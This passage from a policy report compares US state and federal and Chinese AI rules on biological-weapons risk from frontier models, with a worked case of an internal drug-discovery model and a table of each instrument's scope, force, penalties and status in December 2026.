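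If the company were in Shanghai, the Interim Measures would exempt the model because the public cannot use it. The company might still need an ethics committee's approval under the 2026 measures, and the Biosecurity Law would govern any laboratory work that followed.

Next, the company discovers that an employee has been asking the model about a pathogen unrelated to the drug project. This may be more worrying than a stranger asking a chatbot, because the employee may already have training and access to equipment. In California, the employee's questions are still not a critical safety incident until somebody is harmed, but a colleague responsible for such risks could report them to the attorney general with legal protection. In China, Article 14 does not apply because the company is not providing a public service. No other Chinese AI rule appears to require the company to act, though general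 criminal and counter-terrorism law may.

Real internal models are hard to check against this account because their developers are required to publish so little about them. GPT-5.5 was still unreleased during the week SecureBio tested it. If OpenAI had then decided to keep it internal, California's rules on internal use would still have applied, but OpenAI would never have had to publish a transparency report on it.

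California may extend its rules for this stage. In November 2026 the state government recommended mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, wider incident reporting, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If these recommendations became law, an outside tester could examine a model that the developer never meant to release, but someone would still have to decide to include biology in the tests.

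### The obligations compared

The table covers the main instruments that could apply to the three models. "Names biology" means the instrument's text refers to biological weapons or a broader category that includes them.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Names biology? | Legal force | Consequence of breach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: criminal ban on biological weapons | Everyone | Yes | Mandatory | Prison, up to life | In force |
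| US: reporting duty in the 2023 order | Companies above computing thresholds | Yes | None now; formerly mandatory | None now | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
| US: early access under the June 2026 order | No company | No | Voluntary | None in the order | In force; framework unpublished |
| US: CAISI testing agreements | Five developers, on unpublished terms | Unknown | Voluntary | None known | In effect |
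| US: Super Intelligence Force's call for incident reports | No one | Not as reported | Aspirational | None | Reporting process under design in October |
| US: NIST AI 800-1 | No one | Yes | Voluntary | None | Second draft, not finalised |
| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Yes | Mandatory | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only | In force since January 1, 2026 |
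| New York: RAISE Act | The same groups, for models with a link to the state | Yes | Mandatory from January 1, 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only | Enacted, not yet in force |
| Illinois: SB 315 | Frontier developers, with most duties on large ones | Yes | Mandatory from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Enacted, not yet in force |
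| China: Biosecurity Law | Everyone, with extra duties for biological research | Yes | Mandatory | Fines or criminal prosecution | In force since April 2021 |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | Network operators and others | No | Mandatory | Fines up to RMB 10 million; closure | Amended version in force since January 1, 2026 |
| China: Interim Measures | Providers serving the mainland public | No | Mandatory | Warning, correction or suspension; penalties under other laws | In force since August 15, 2023 |
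| China: AI ethics review measures | Organisations whose AI research poses ethical risks | No | Mandatory | Penalties under other laws | Trial measures, issued April 2026 |
| China: GB/T 45654-2025 | No one by law; applicants for registration in practice | No | Voluntary | Possible failure to register | In force since November 1, 2025 |
| China: TC260-003 | No one by law | Yes, in one sentence | Voluntary | None of its own | Largely replaced by GB/T 45654-2025 |
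| China: AI Safety Governance Framework | No one | Yes in versions 1.0 and 2.0; unclear in 3.0 | Aspirational | None | Version 3.0, September 2026 |
| China: industry alliance's safety commitments | 22 signatories, by promise only | No | Voluntary | None | Updated July 2025 |
| China: Frontier AI Risk Management Framework | Developers that adopt it, by choice | Yes | Voluntary | None | Published July 2025 |

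Most of China's binding rules do not name biology, which appears mainly in non-binding texts. The Biosecurity Law is the clear exception, although it does not specify what a chatbot developer must test. Some non-binding texts, such as GB/T 45654-2025 and the industry alliance's commitments, also leave biology out, so the need to make rules enforceable does not fully explain the omission.

In the United States, apart from the general criminal ban, the binding duties that name biology and apply to model developers come from state law. In December 2026, only California's are in force. New York and Illinois will add theirs in January, but all three states use the same computing threshold, so the Beijing company's model would still fall outside their laws.
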